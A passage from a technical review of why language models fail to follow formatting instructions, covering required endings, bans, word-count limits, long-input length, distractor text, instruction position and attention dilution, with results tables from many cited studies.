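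Reasoning models overrun in a similar way. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that about half of their reasoning tokens come after the answer has settled, which it measured by forcing the model to answer at intermediate points.

### The order of the answers

In the "Peace!" case, o4-mini wrote six verses, ended the song correctly, and then added 135 tokens summarising a news story about a man who killed another man with a single punch. It made the same mistake with this song prompt in all three runs. Two other orders would have satisfied the checker:

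- **Summary first.** The model summarises the article, then writes the song and stops after "Peace!" This satisfies the prompt on any reading.
- **Delayed ending.** The model writes the verses, then the summary, and only then "Peace!" The response ends correctly, though a reader would find it odd to have a news summary before the song's last word.

To put the summary first, the model has to depart from the order of the prompt at its first token. To delay the ending, it has to leave "Peace!" off the end of the last verse, where a song would normally have it. Once it has written the song and "Peace!", it can't go back. It can then either stop without writing the summary or write the summary after "Peace!". Repeating "Peace!" after the summary would pass a check of the last word, but the first "Peace!" would still have words after it. In all four two-task examples that Mittal prints, the model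 answers in prompt order.

Avoiding the mistake therefore takes some planning, and there is decent evidence that models represent facts about text they haven't written yet. Most of it comes from probes, small models trained to read a property from hidden states. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden states for a prompt already encode properties of the whole response, including its length, before the model has written any of it. *LARFT* (2026) reports that a probe can estimate the final length from the first generated token, mainly from around the tenth layer onward. A running count of the text so far is available from the second layer.

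But a model may encode this information without using it to plan. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that hidden states encode the remaining length in a simple linear form, but it avoids the word "plan" because its experiments don't show that the model uses the estimate. Models also seem to anticipate specific words only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well a probe could predict later tokens from one hidden state in a reasoning trace. The correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time only for the next two steps. How far ahead models plan also depends on the task, according to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025).

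A model can aim for a specific last word when that word is close. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a model that had to write sentences of a set length ending in a set word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Its sentences were almost exactly the right length for targets of up to 10 words, and the median error was still under four words when the target was 24.

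The "Peace!" prompt still looks manageable, because a model can answer two requests in the opposite order without foreseeing the last verse. o4-mini failed even though it writes hidden reasoning before its answer and could have worked out the order there. It may have read the rule as applying only to the song, or it may have answered the requests in sequence out of habit.

Swapping the requests would be a good test. If the prompt asks for the summary first and the song second, a model that answers in that order has no task left after writing "Peace!" Responses that fail to end with "Peace!" should then nearly disappear if the unfinished task was causing them, but many should remain if the extra task makes the model lose track of the rule.

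*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared five sizes of the Qwen3 model with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the models were consistently worse at ending with an exact phrase, but they tended to do as well or better at following rules about total length and the first word of a given paragraph.

### Drops by type of constraint

Mittal concludes that terminal constraints are the most vulnerable kind. The figures come from prompts with one added arithmetic problem. They show how many percentage points compliance fell for the types at each extreme, and a minus sign means that it rose:

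| Constraint | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ending | 17 | 50 | 17 |
| JSON (a data format) | −6 | 17 | 50 |
| Number of bullet points | 12 | 44 | 11 |
| All capital letters | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| No commas | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Forbidden words | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Number of words | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each type had only six prompts, which Mittal ran three times each. A 17-point drop is three responses out of 18, equivalent to one prompt failing in every run. The evidence that endings are fragile is therefore equivalent to three prompts failing in DeepSeek and one in each of the other models. Mittal says that individual figures are only indicative and relies on the pattern across types. That pattern is also weaker than it looks, because Mittal's discussion counts JSON and bullet points as terminal constraints, although neither is mainly about the end of a response and the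 paper's own list classifies them as structural and counting constraints.

The arithmetic problem always came after the task with the required ending. If models always finished the first answer, including its ending, before starting the second, nearly every response to the combined prompts should have failed. Compliance fell by only 17 points for o4-mini and Llama, so unless it was already very low, these models often put the phrase last. Some of the difference may come from how clearly each prompt said what the phrase had to finish.

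Results for postscripts also suggest that putting text last isn't the main difficulty. In Mittal's experiment with several constraints at once, DeepSeek met the request for a closing "P.S." every time and Llama 98.6% of the time, but o4-mini did so only 77.8% of the time. Two-thirds of those prompts also contained arithmetic. Unlike "Peace!", which is part of the song, a postscript by definition comes after everything else.

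A fairer test of position would compare a required opening with a required closing. Eliav's essay prompts required an exact first word and an exact last sentence, but the published results combine these rules with the others. An automatic check for repeated text flagged 72 responses, and 29 of those never reached a valid closing sentence. The other 43, all from Qwen models, contained a complete and compliant essay, but with leaked planning text or a second copy of the essay around it. Eliav extracted and scored the compliant copy. This is reasonable for measuring whether a model can follow the rules, but it doesn't penalize a model for writing past the correct ending.

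In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared requirements for the beginning and end of a text. They asked seven models to write short business texts, such as a marketing email, under one to 20 constraints. One constraint required a special marker at the beginning, another required one at the end, and a third banned certain keywords.

| Model | Opening marker | Closing marker | Banned keywords |
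|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.2% | 95.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 97.6% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100.0% | 95.5% | 90.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 92.2% | 84.9% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

On average, models met the closing requirement about two percentage points less often than the opening one. Only DeepSeek-R1 8B had a gap of more than five points. These prompts contain a single writing task, so the response ends when the task does. A required ending is then only slightly harder than a required beginning. This supports the idea that much of the trouble in Mittal's experiment comes from the work still to do after the ending.

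Unfinished work can't explain every failure. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same tasks and constraints with and without an assigned role. One pair of prompts asked for code to predict sepsis, explained in exactly eight sentences and finishing with "End of clinical framework." The only difference was that one prompt included the words "as a data scientist". Adding a role lowered strict adherence by 17 to 30 points in every model, and rules about the content of the response body suffered more than rules about its outer structure. The role added no second task, and the drop was practically unchanged after adjusting for the length of the answers. A role seems to pull the response toward what an expert would normally write, which can conflict with arbitrary rules about its content.

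### Why bans on commas usually hold

Mittal attributes the difference between required endings and bans to when the model has to act. A ban on commas applies at every token, so the model can enforce it throughout the response. The model can't act on a required ending until the response is nearly over, and by then the instruction has lost influence.

But every token is also an opportunity to fail. If the risk of breaking a ban is $r$ at each token, the chance that a response of $n$ tokens gets through is

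$$P(\text{no violation}) = (1 - r)^n$$

The chance of passing is the same kind of product as in the stopping formula, with the risk of a violation at each token in place of the chance of ending. At a risk of 0.1% per token, a response of 600 tokens, about the average in these prompts, passes only 55% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the risk has to be below 0.009%, or about one in 12,000. Continuous enforcement alone therefore doesn't explain near-perfect scores. The model also has to suppress the forbidden token very strongly wherever it would otherwise be likely.

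The risk of breaking a no-comma rule is concentrated at the few points where a comma would be natural. If a 600-token response has 30 such points, the model has to avoid a comma at each of them more than 99.8% of the time to follow the rule in 95% of responses. That is demanding, but the same few tokens are forbidden throughout, and avoiding them doesn't depend on how much text is still to come. A ban on particular words can be easier still, because a song about Macedon might never need the banned word.

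The rule about capital letters is a problem for Mittal's account. It applies throughout the response, as the comma ban does, yet compliance fell by 17 to 22 points in all three models. In o4-mini and Llama, the drop was at least as large as for exact endings. The capitals rule conflicts with normal writing far more often than the comma ban does, because nearly every word is more common in lowercase, while commas are needed only now and then. How often a rule conflicts with normal writing, and how strongly each time, predicts these results better than whether the rule is continuous or deferred.

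Models don't always obey bans, either. The five open models that Purpura and colleagues tested avoided the banned keywords in only 75% to 91% of responses, and four of them did worse on this constraint than on the closing marker. The prompts averaged about ten constraints each, so these figures aren't comparable with Mittal's.

### Word limits as stopping rules

To meet an exact word count, a model has to count the words it writes. When it reaches the required number, it must both complete the response and make the end-of-sequence token the most probable next token. It can stop too early or too late.

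Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for short factual answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Their main results cover 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words", 49.5% of responses had the right length, and the misses averaged about 1.4 words. When the researchers accepted any length from 8 to 12 words, six of the models succeeded 89.4% of the time. These models can stop at roughly the right length, but they can't be relied on to stop at an exact word.

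Wording changed both the success rate and the direction of the errors. These results come from a repeat of the experiment with more wordings:

| Instruction | Exact | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.2% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% | 52.1% | 13.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 27.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
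| Use no word count except N | 18.7% | 44.0% | 37.3% |

With the plain wording, models more often stopped too early than ran on, so running on isn't a universal tendency. Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain the lower scores. In a separate comparison, nine models scored 36.7% with an entirely positive sentence that put the number at the end, against 54.9% with the plain instruction. Human readers mostly understood the different wordings as the same request. A drop measured with one phrasing of a length rule may therefore be quite different with another.

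The near-perfect short sentences in the "telescope" experiment seem to conflict with these results, but the difference between the tasks probably matters. A model that can write any sentence about a telescope can add or remove an adjective to reach the right length, whereas a factual answer must include certain content. The experiments also used different models.

One way around the problem is to make the count visible. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) proposes a prompt that instructs the model to write a numbered marker before each word, counting down from the target, and to stop when it writes zero. The model can then get the next number from the previous marker instead of keeping a hidden count. The zero is also a cue to stop, at the point where the end-of-sequence token has to become the most probable one. The required word in the "Peace!" prompt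 is a similar cue, but it no longer marks the end of the work when the model still has a summary to write.

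## Long inputs: length, irrelevant text and position

A prompt can also get longer without adding a task. Suppose someone pastes a long biography of Alexander between the rule about "Peace!" and the request for a song. The prompt gains thousands of tokens, some of the new text may influence the response, and the rule is now much further from where the model starts writing. Most tests of long prompts change length, content and position together, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it.

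Most of these tests also measure recall (whether a model can report a fact from the input) or task accuracy (whether it solves a problem) rather than adherence. A model might quote the rule about "Peace!" perfectly when asked and still end the song another way, so both measures are indirect evidence of whether it follows instructions.

### Length by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came close to isolating the effect of length. They tested models on problems that models usually solve when the prompt is short: school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, small programming tasks, and adding up three variables from a list of 50. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, then put unrelated essays between the two. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question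 word for word. With the prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts, so failure to find the evidence explains little of the loss.

Essays might still distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With no filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100 and then, three steps later, that it didn't have the value of x2. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B, lost at least 7 points on every task.

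Du and colleagues then blocked the models' attention to the filler altogether. The models could draw on exactly the same text as in the short prompt, but the evidence and the question kept their distant positions. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
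| School arithmetic | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

In another test, they put the spaces at the start of the prompt, so that the evidence came right before the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

These two controls suggest that length hurts these models in at least two ways. Blocked tokens receive no attention, so they can't take any away from the evidence, and the likely cause is the distance between the evidence and the question. When the spaces come first, that distance stays the same, but the spaces can still take some of the attention.

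Larger models did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added up every set of variables correctly. On arithmetic, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. The published figures for Claude are hard to use because its results for adding variables match its programming results to the decimal, which looks like a copying error. Its multiple-choice accuracy also fell by 67.6 points, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o.

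The experiment also provides little evidence about how well models follow early instructions. The question, including any format requirements, always came at the end, so although the models had to reason from facts far back in the input, they never had to follow an instruction placed there.

### Recall up to half a million tokens

Eliav, whose essay prompts contained up to 160 rules, also tested recall over much longer inputs. The text was an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program had assembled it from random tables, so no model could have seen it in training. Eliav gave five models between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text and had them answer questions such as what the star in the Flasb system is called. The same facts were presented in four formats: plain lines, Markdown (text with symbols for headings and bold type), prose, and tables.

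Up to a nominal 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every format. The formats diverged beyond that:

| Model and nominal length | Plain | Markdown | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 38.3% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 85.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 86.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
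| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 93.3% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Token count can't explain Haiku's collapse on plain text, because the plain-text version was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the tables. But plain text was Sonnet 5's best format at the longest setting, so no format is safe in general. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, asked three times each.

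At 512,000 tokens, three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers about the Markdown text were refusals in which it said it had too little information. Eliav also asked models to confirm false claims, for example that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000. They rarely agreed, but they declined to answer more often as the text got longer. Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at the shortest length to 89.6% at 128,000 tokens, and Sonnet 5's rose from 15.4% to 78.8% at 512,000. Both models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, whose limits may well be higher.

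A model that recalls facts well at 64,000 tokens can still do worse at other tasks of that length. *LEAPS* (2026) tested models from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and found that recall stayed fairly steady, while the ability to track a long series of changes declined throughout. Recall also depends on how closely the question's wording matches the text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives an example from NoLiMa, a benchmark that removes words shared by the question and the relevant text. The question asks which character has been to Helsinki, but the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Kutomanov reports that 11 of the 13 models in that benchmark scored less than half of their short-input accuracy at 32,000 tokens, and that GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

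An instruction is arguably more like the Kiasma sentence than an encyclopedia entry, because no question points the model back to it. Simple recall tests may therefore overestimate how well a model keeps following a rule in a long input.

### Adherence in longer inputs

Two 2026 experiments measured adherence directly, with different results.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested Claude Code, an agent that reads a file of standing instructions before it works on a program. One instruction was to start every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan varied the length of the file by adding or removing other project conventions. In the main experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, adherence was 60.0% with 25 lines, 65.2% with 100, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. In a Bayesian analysis, these results were about ten times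 more likely if file length had no effect than if it had one. Without the instruction, the agent never wrote the comment in 524 functions, so its use of the comment can be attributed to the instruction.

The choice of programming task mattered far more, with adherence ranging from 45.1% to 84.4% across tasks. Even a 500-line instruction file is short for a model that can read a million tokens, and the agent also had to read the program's code whatever the file's length. The result is good evidence that a moderately longer instruction file does no harm, but weak evidence about a 200-page document.

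In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that adding about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text could make models break formatting rules much more often. Twelve models read a file with eight rules, such as never using bullet points and starting every response with "STATUS:", and then investigated a simulated software failure. In one condition, they also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools they didn't need, which raised the average context at the fifth turn, the earliest checkpoint, from 2,639 to 12,623 tokens. The share of responses that broke at least one rule rose in eight of the 12 models, for example from 27% to 63% in Mistral Large 3 and from 3% to 23% in Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in either condition. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every response, so their share couldn't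 rise.

By turn 25, the difference had disappeared or nearly disappeared in seven of those eight models, partly because they were breaking more rules even without the extra tools. The individual rates are rough, since most come from about 30 responses.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Gamage gave two models neutral descriptions of monitoring tools in place of the cloud tool descriptions. The neutral descriptions had the same structure but were longer, averaging 620 tokens each compared with 482. Across all checkpoints, the cloud tools had raised the failure rate by 12.7 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 in Llama. Gamage attributes 38% of Gemini's increase and none of Llama's to the number of tokens, and the rest to the content of the descriptions.

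Those percentages are too precise for a sample of 180 responses per condition. Even Llama's whole 7.3-point increase isn't statistically significant in a simple comparison of the two rates. A more modest conclusion is that longer but blander padding did less harm. The cloud tools were also more plausible to use or discuss while fixing a broken web service, so they may have reduced the rules' influence on the response.

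### Text that competes with the target

Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single irrelevant sentence can mislead a model. They added such a sentence to school arithmetic problems to make a benchmark, GSM-IC, and the models of the time solved far fewer of the problems. One sentence barely changes the length of a prompt, so the drop must come mostly from the sentence's content.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built a broader test called CogLoadBench. They borrow the idea of extraneous load from psychology, where it means difficulty that comes from the way a problem is presented instead of from the problem itself. They gave five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters three kinds of problem: arithmetic word problems, chains of facts ("A becomes B", "B transforms to C"), and analogies in which the model has to work out a hidden coding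 rule from examples. Each prompt contained one target problem among several others, then repeated the target question and told the model to answer only that. The researchers varied five things:

- the number of other problems in the prompt
- how similar those problems were to the target
- whether the model also had to remember three words, count a keyword or do some arithmetic
- whether the statements came in order or shuffled
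- whether the prompt stated every detail or left one for the model to infer

The third factor, which they call task interference, is the one most like an added task. These are average accuracies on the target problem:

| Target problem | No extra task | Remember words | Count a keyword | Do arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
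| Analogy | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

The drops are modest, and the standard errors are around one or two points, so the smaller drops could be noise. They are also drops in task accuracy, while those Mittal reports from an added task are drops in adherence.

Extra problems lowered accuracy most when they suggested a competing answer. A moderate number of them had little effect on arithmetic and chains of facts, where the question makes clear which problem it refers to. Accuracy fell much more on analogies, because every extra problem contained examples of another possible coding rule. With the number of problems fixed, making them more similar to the target lowered accuracy on arithmetic and especially on analogies, but not on chains of facts.

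If constraints behave the same way, a model should be less likely to drop the "Peace!" ending when the added text is a biography of Alexander than when it is a collection of letters that all end with "Yours faithfully". CogLoadBench doesn't test this, but the test would be easy to run. The idea fits Mittal's finding that a long news article weakened earlier instructions less than five short arithmetic problems did.

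The largest drops in CogLoadBench came without any added text. Shuffling together the statements of all the arithmetic problems lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%. Making the model infer one detail of a chain lowered it from 91.3% to 54.4%. If a long prompt is also disordered or leaves details implicit, those problems may therefore contribute more to a low score than its length does.

Gupta and colleagues also propose an Extraneous Load Score, which estimates load before the model writes anything. They calculate 30 features of the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, such as how strongly its units respond and how much its representations change from layer to layer. They train a small neural network on these features to tell easy versions of a problem from harder ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.998 for shuffled statements, where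 prompt length doesn't help tell the versions apart, and 0.924 for similar distractors.

High scores like these show that the model's internal activity differs between the two versions, but not that the difference causes errors. The score was lowest, at 0.705, for missing details, even though they caused the biggest drop in any of the tests. Using the score to adjust a model's internal activity improved results on two sets of questions about long documents by an average of only 0.42 points. The score may become a useful warning signal, but it doesn't yet measure how much a prompt puts an instruction at risk.

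Competing text can lower accuracy even when the total length doesn't change. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and had to report the last value of each item. At a fixed input length, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two items and below 5% with 46.

Chroma found that distractors lower recall more in longer inputs. Its researchers tested 18 models at eight input lengths, hiding a sentence in essays or scientific papers and asking about it. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The correct sentence said to write every week, while a distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. A single distractor lowered recall, and four lowered it further. Recall also fell faster as inputs grew when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning.

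Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that developers can send shorter prompts. The company has published its code, and its findings agree with those of researchers who have no such interest. But this is another test of recall, so the conclusion that models become "increasingly unreliable" with length may not apply to formatting rules.

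### Beginning, middle and end

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models answered questions about a set of documents most accurately when the relevant one came first (a primacy effect) or last (a recency effect). They were least accurate when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. The same curve appeared in a model that hadn't yet been trained on examples that put the instruction first, although such training was one suspected cause.

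Some recent models still show the U-shape. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports it at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. In other tests it is weak or absent. Chroma placed its hidden sentence at 11 different positions and saw no notable difference. *Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts* (2024) found that the best position for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo changed with input length and prompt layout. All of these results concern finding or using facts.

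McMillan tested whether position affects adherence by moving the "// @tracked" instruction through a 250-line file. Adherence was 67.7% when the instruction was near the top, 64.0% in the middle and 61.8% on the last line. These differences aren't statistically significant. The experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points, but it rules out a deep dip in the middle of a file of that size.

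Purpura and colleagues tested business texts with up to 20 constraints and also compared how reliably models followed constraints at different places in the list. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. The prompts averaged only 222 words, so these results show an effect of order rather than of distance across a long document.

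The calculation favours early constraints, however. For each rank $p$, it averages over every response whose prompt had at least $p$ constraints:

$$\mathrm{PosCC}_p = \frac{\text{responses in } R_p \text{ that meet the constraint at rank } p}{|R_p|}, \qquad R_p = \{r : |C_r| \ge p\}$$

Here $|C_r|$ is the number of constraints in the prompt for response $r$. The score at rank 1 averages over all lists, while the score at rank 20 includes only the longest ones. Suppose a model meets 95% of constraints in lists of up to ten and 85% in longer lists, at every rank. If all list lengths are equally common, its score is 90% at rank 1 and 85% at rank 20. This difference looks like a primacy effect but comes entirely from list length. The recency effects are more convincing, because they appear despite this bias.

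Shuffling the same constraints avoids the problem. Kutomanov describes a study by Li and colleagues that shuffled lists of required words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 more often included words from early in the list, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 more often included later ones. The two sizes of Llama 2 showed opposite patterns, so a rule such as "put the important constraint first" can't be right for every model.

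Adherence can also depend on which message carries the rules. In Eliav's essay experiment with 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) found a wider range for instructions about how to carry out a task, from 26% adherence when they appeared in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated them. But an instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its placement. A tool's description is an odd place for a command, so the 26% figure may reflect how much authority the models gave commands there.

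### Before or after a document

Suppose a user wants a model to summarise a long report in exactly three sentences. The instruction can go above or below the report. In a text generator, attention runs only backward, meaning that the model processes each part of the text using only what came before it. If the instruction comes first, the model can use it while processing every part of the report, but the report separates it from the summary. Putting the instruction last places it right next to the summary, but the model can't use it while processing the report.

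Experiments have given mixed results on whether models perform tasks better with instructions before or after a long text. *BAMBOO* (2023) tested instructions before the text, after it, and in both places. With the instruction only at the beginning, performance commonly fell as the text grew, and in the 16,000-token tests models often seemed to forget the task. Models usually performed worse with the instruction first on tasks such as question answering, where the instruction refers to particular content. The best position still varied with the model and the task.

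*Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts* found the opposite for GPT-4-era models. They performed considerably worse when the instruction came only after the document than in any of three layouts that had it at the start. One of those three also repeated the instruction at the end, with about the same results as the other two.

Training can change which instruction position works best. *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) trained models on examples with the instruction after the source text. This improved translation for language pairs missing from the training examples by up to 9.7 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The other experiments may therefore disagree partly because developers arranged their training examples differently.

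Distance from the instruction isn't the only difficulty, either. *LongIns* (2024) compared one instruction at the start of a long exam with the same instruction before every question. Scores were higher with the repeated version, but GPT-4o's still fell from 76.31 at 256 tokens to 51.15 at 16,384, although an instruction was always close by. (Longer exams also contain more questions.)

None of these comparisons scored a formatting rule separately from the task. In the report example, they would measure whether the summary was good, not whether it had three sentences. *LIFBench* (2024) tests instruction following in long inputs, but it always puts the instruction last, so it can't compare the two positions. A direct test would keep the request for a summary in one place and move only the three-sentence rule.

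Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and other current models, recommends putting documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top of the prompt, above the question and instructions. It says this improves performance in all models but gives no figure. In an older page for models with 200,000-token windows, Anthropic said that placing the question at the end could improve response quality by up to 30% in its tests. The 30% figure is a maximum for overall quality, so it doesn't predict how much more often a model would follow a three-sentence limit.

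Starting with GPT-6.2, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces places the text in its "instructions" field after the rest of the input. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* discusses this change in terms of caching, which lets the company reuse its processing of a prompt's opening when that opening stays the same. The page makes no claim about whether the model follows instructions better in the later position, and it tells developers to put instructions that they reuse at the very beginning. A developer who applies the same rules to thousands of reports therefore has a financial reason to put them first, even if the model would follow them better at the end.

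## How an early instruction loses influence inside the model

The weights in an attention head add up to one, so an instruction's share of attention tends to fall as more text follows it. Researchers call this attention dilution, and many use it to explain why models stop following early instructions. Connecting dilution to behaviour is harder than explaining the arithmetic, because a head's weights are an unreliable guide to which text the model uses.

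### The arithmetic of dilution

Take an instruction of $P$ tokens in a context of $n$ tokens. Suppose that a head gives every other token the same score $s$ and every instruction token the score $s + b$, so that $b$ is the instruction's advantage. (Researchers call these scores logits.) When the head turns scores into weights, each instruction token counts for $e^{s+b}$ and each other token for $e^s$. The factor $e^s$ cancels, which leaves

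$$\text{share} = \frac{P e^b}{P e^b + n - P}$$

With no advantage, $b$ is 0 and the share is just $P/n$. A 30-token instruction then has 30% of the attention among 100 tokens and 2% among 1,530. To keep 30% in the longer text, it needs

$$e^b = \frac{0.3 \times 1500}{0.7 \times 30} \approx 21.4, \qquad b \approx 3.1$$

So each instruction token has to receive about 21 times the weight of any other token. This advantage only delays the decline, and the share still falls to about 4% at 15,030 tokens. To keep the share constant, $b$ has to grow with the logarithm of the context length.

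A trained attention head can give some tokens much more weight than others, and this preference can change from one step to the next. The formula therefore shows how strongly a head would need to favor an instruction, not the share of attention the instruction actually gets. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the decline in long conversations to dilution, on the premise that standard attention gives every token equal weight. That is roughly true of a network with random weights, but not necessarily of a trained one.

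Dilution also can't explain every effect of length, since accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues blocked all attention to the filler in a long prompt.

### Drift and attention in conversations

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured both adherence and attention, though in different models. To measure adherence, they had two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be joyful. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the message it was about to answer with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was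 in French.

The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. Averaged over 200 conversations, scores fell gradually across the eight rounds. GPT-3.5's scores fell less, but still by about 10%.

The tested copy also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, although it had seen only the messages written under that prompt. If dilution were the only cause, the model should have returned to its default behaviour, so this looks more like imitation of the surrounding text. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because drift persisted when the other copy had no system prompt.

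Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one head of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (the 11th in layer 24) over 12 conversations. The share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the start of its next reply. They report that instability and falling attention occur together, and treat the causal link as a hypothesis.

They also offer a geometric explanation for the steps. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which defines a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, if the system prompt's tokens lie within a narrow cone of directions, the tokens the model generates from them stay close to that cone. A user's words can point elsewhere and widen the cone, so the system prompt's directions make up a smaller share of it.

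The proof leaves out much of a real model, including its feed-forward layers, and it compares the sizes of cones instead of calculating attention. One of its results, that random user tokens will widen the cone to the entire space, is guaranteed only after about four tokens per dimension. The 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 dimensions, so it would need about 33,000 tokens, eight times its context window.

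### How quickly a prompt's trace fades

A prompt affects later text in two ways. The model can attend to the prompt itself, and it can attend to text that the prompt has already shaped. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, separates them by comparing two prompts followed by exactly the same human-written passage. Any remaining difference in the model's hidden states must then come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset. (The title refers to black holes, which retain almost no detail about the matter that formed them.)

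The pairs of prompts differed in one word, in phrasing, in language, or completely. The models were small: Pythia versions with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. As the number of tokens $t$ since the prompt grew, the offset shrank approximately as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ would be 1 if the offset shrank exactly as fast as a fixed prompt's share of uniform attention. These are the measured exponents, averaged over the four kinds of pair:

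| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer, untrained | Last layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | not measured | 0.95 | not measured | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, the exponents are mostly about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the prompt's influence fade faster with distance. When the distance grows tenfold, the offset falls to 25% of its size with an exponent of 0.6, to 45% with 0.35, and to 10% with 1.

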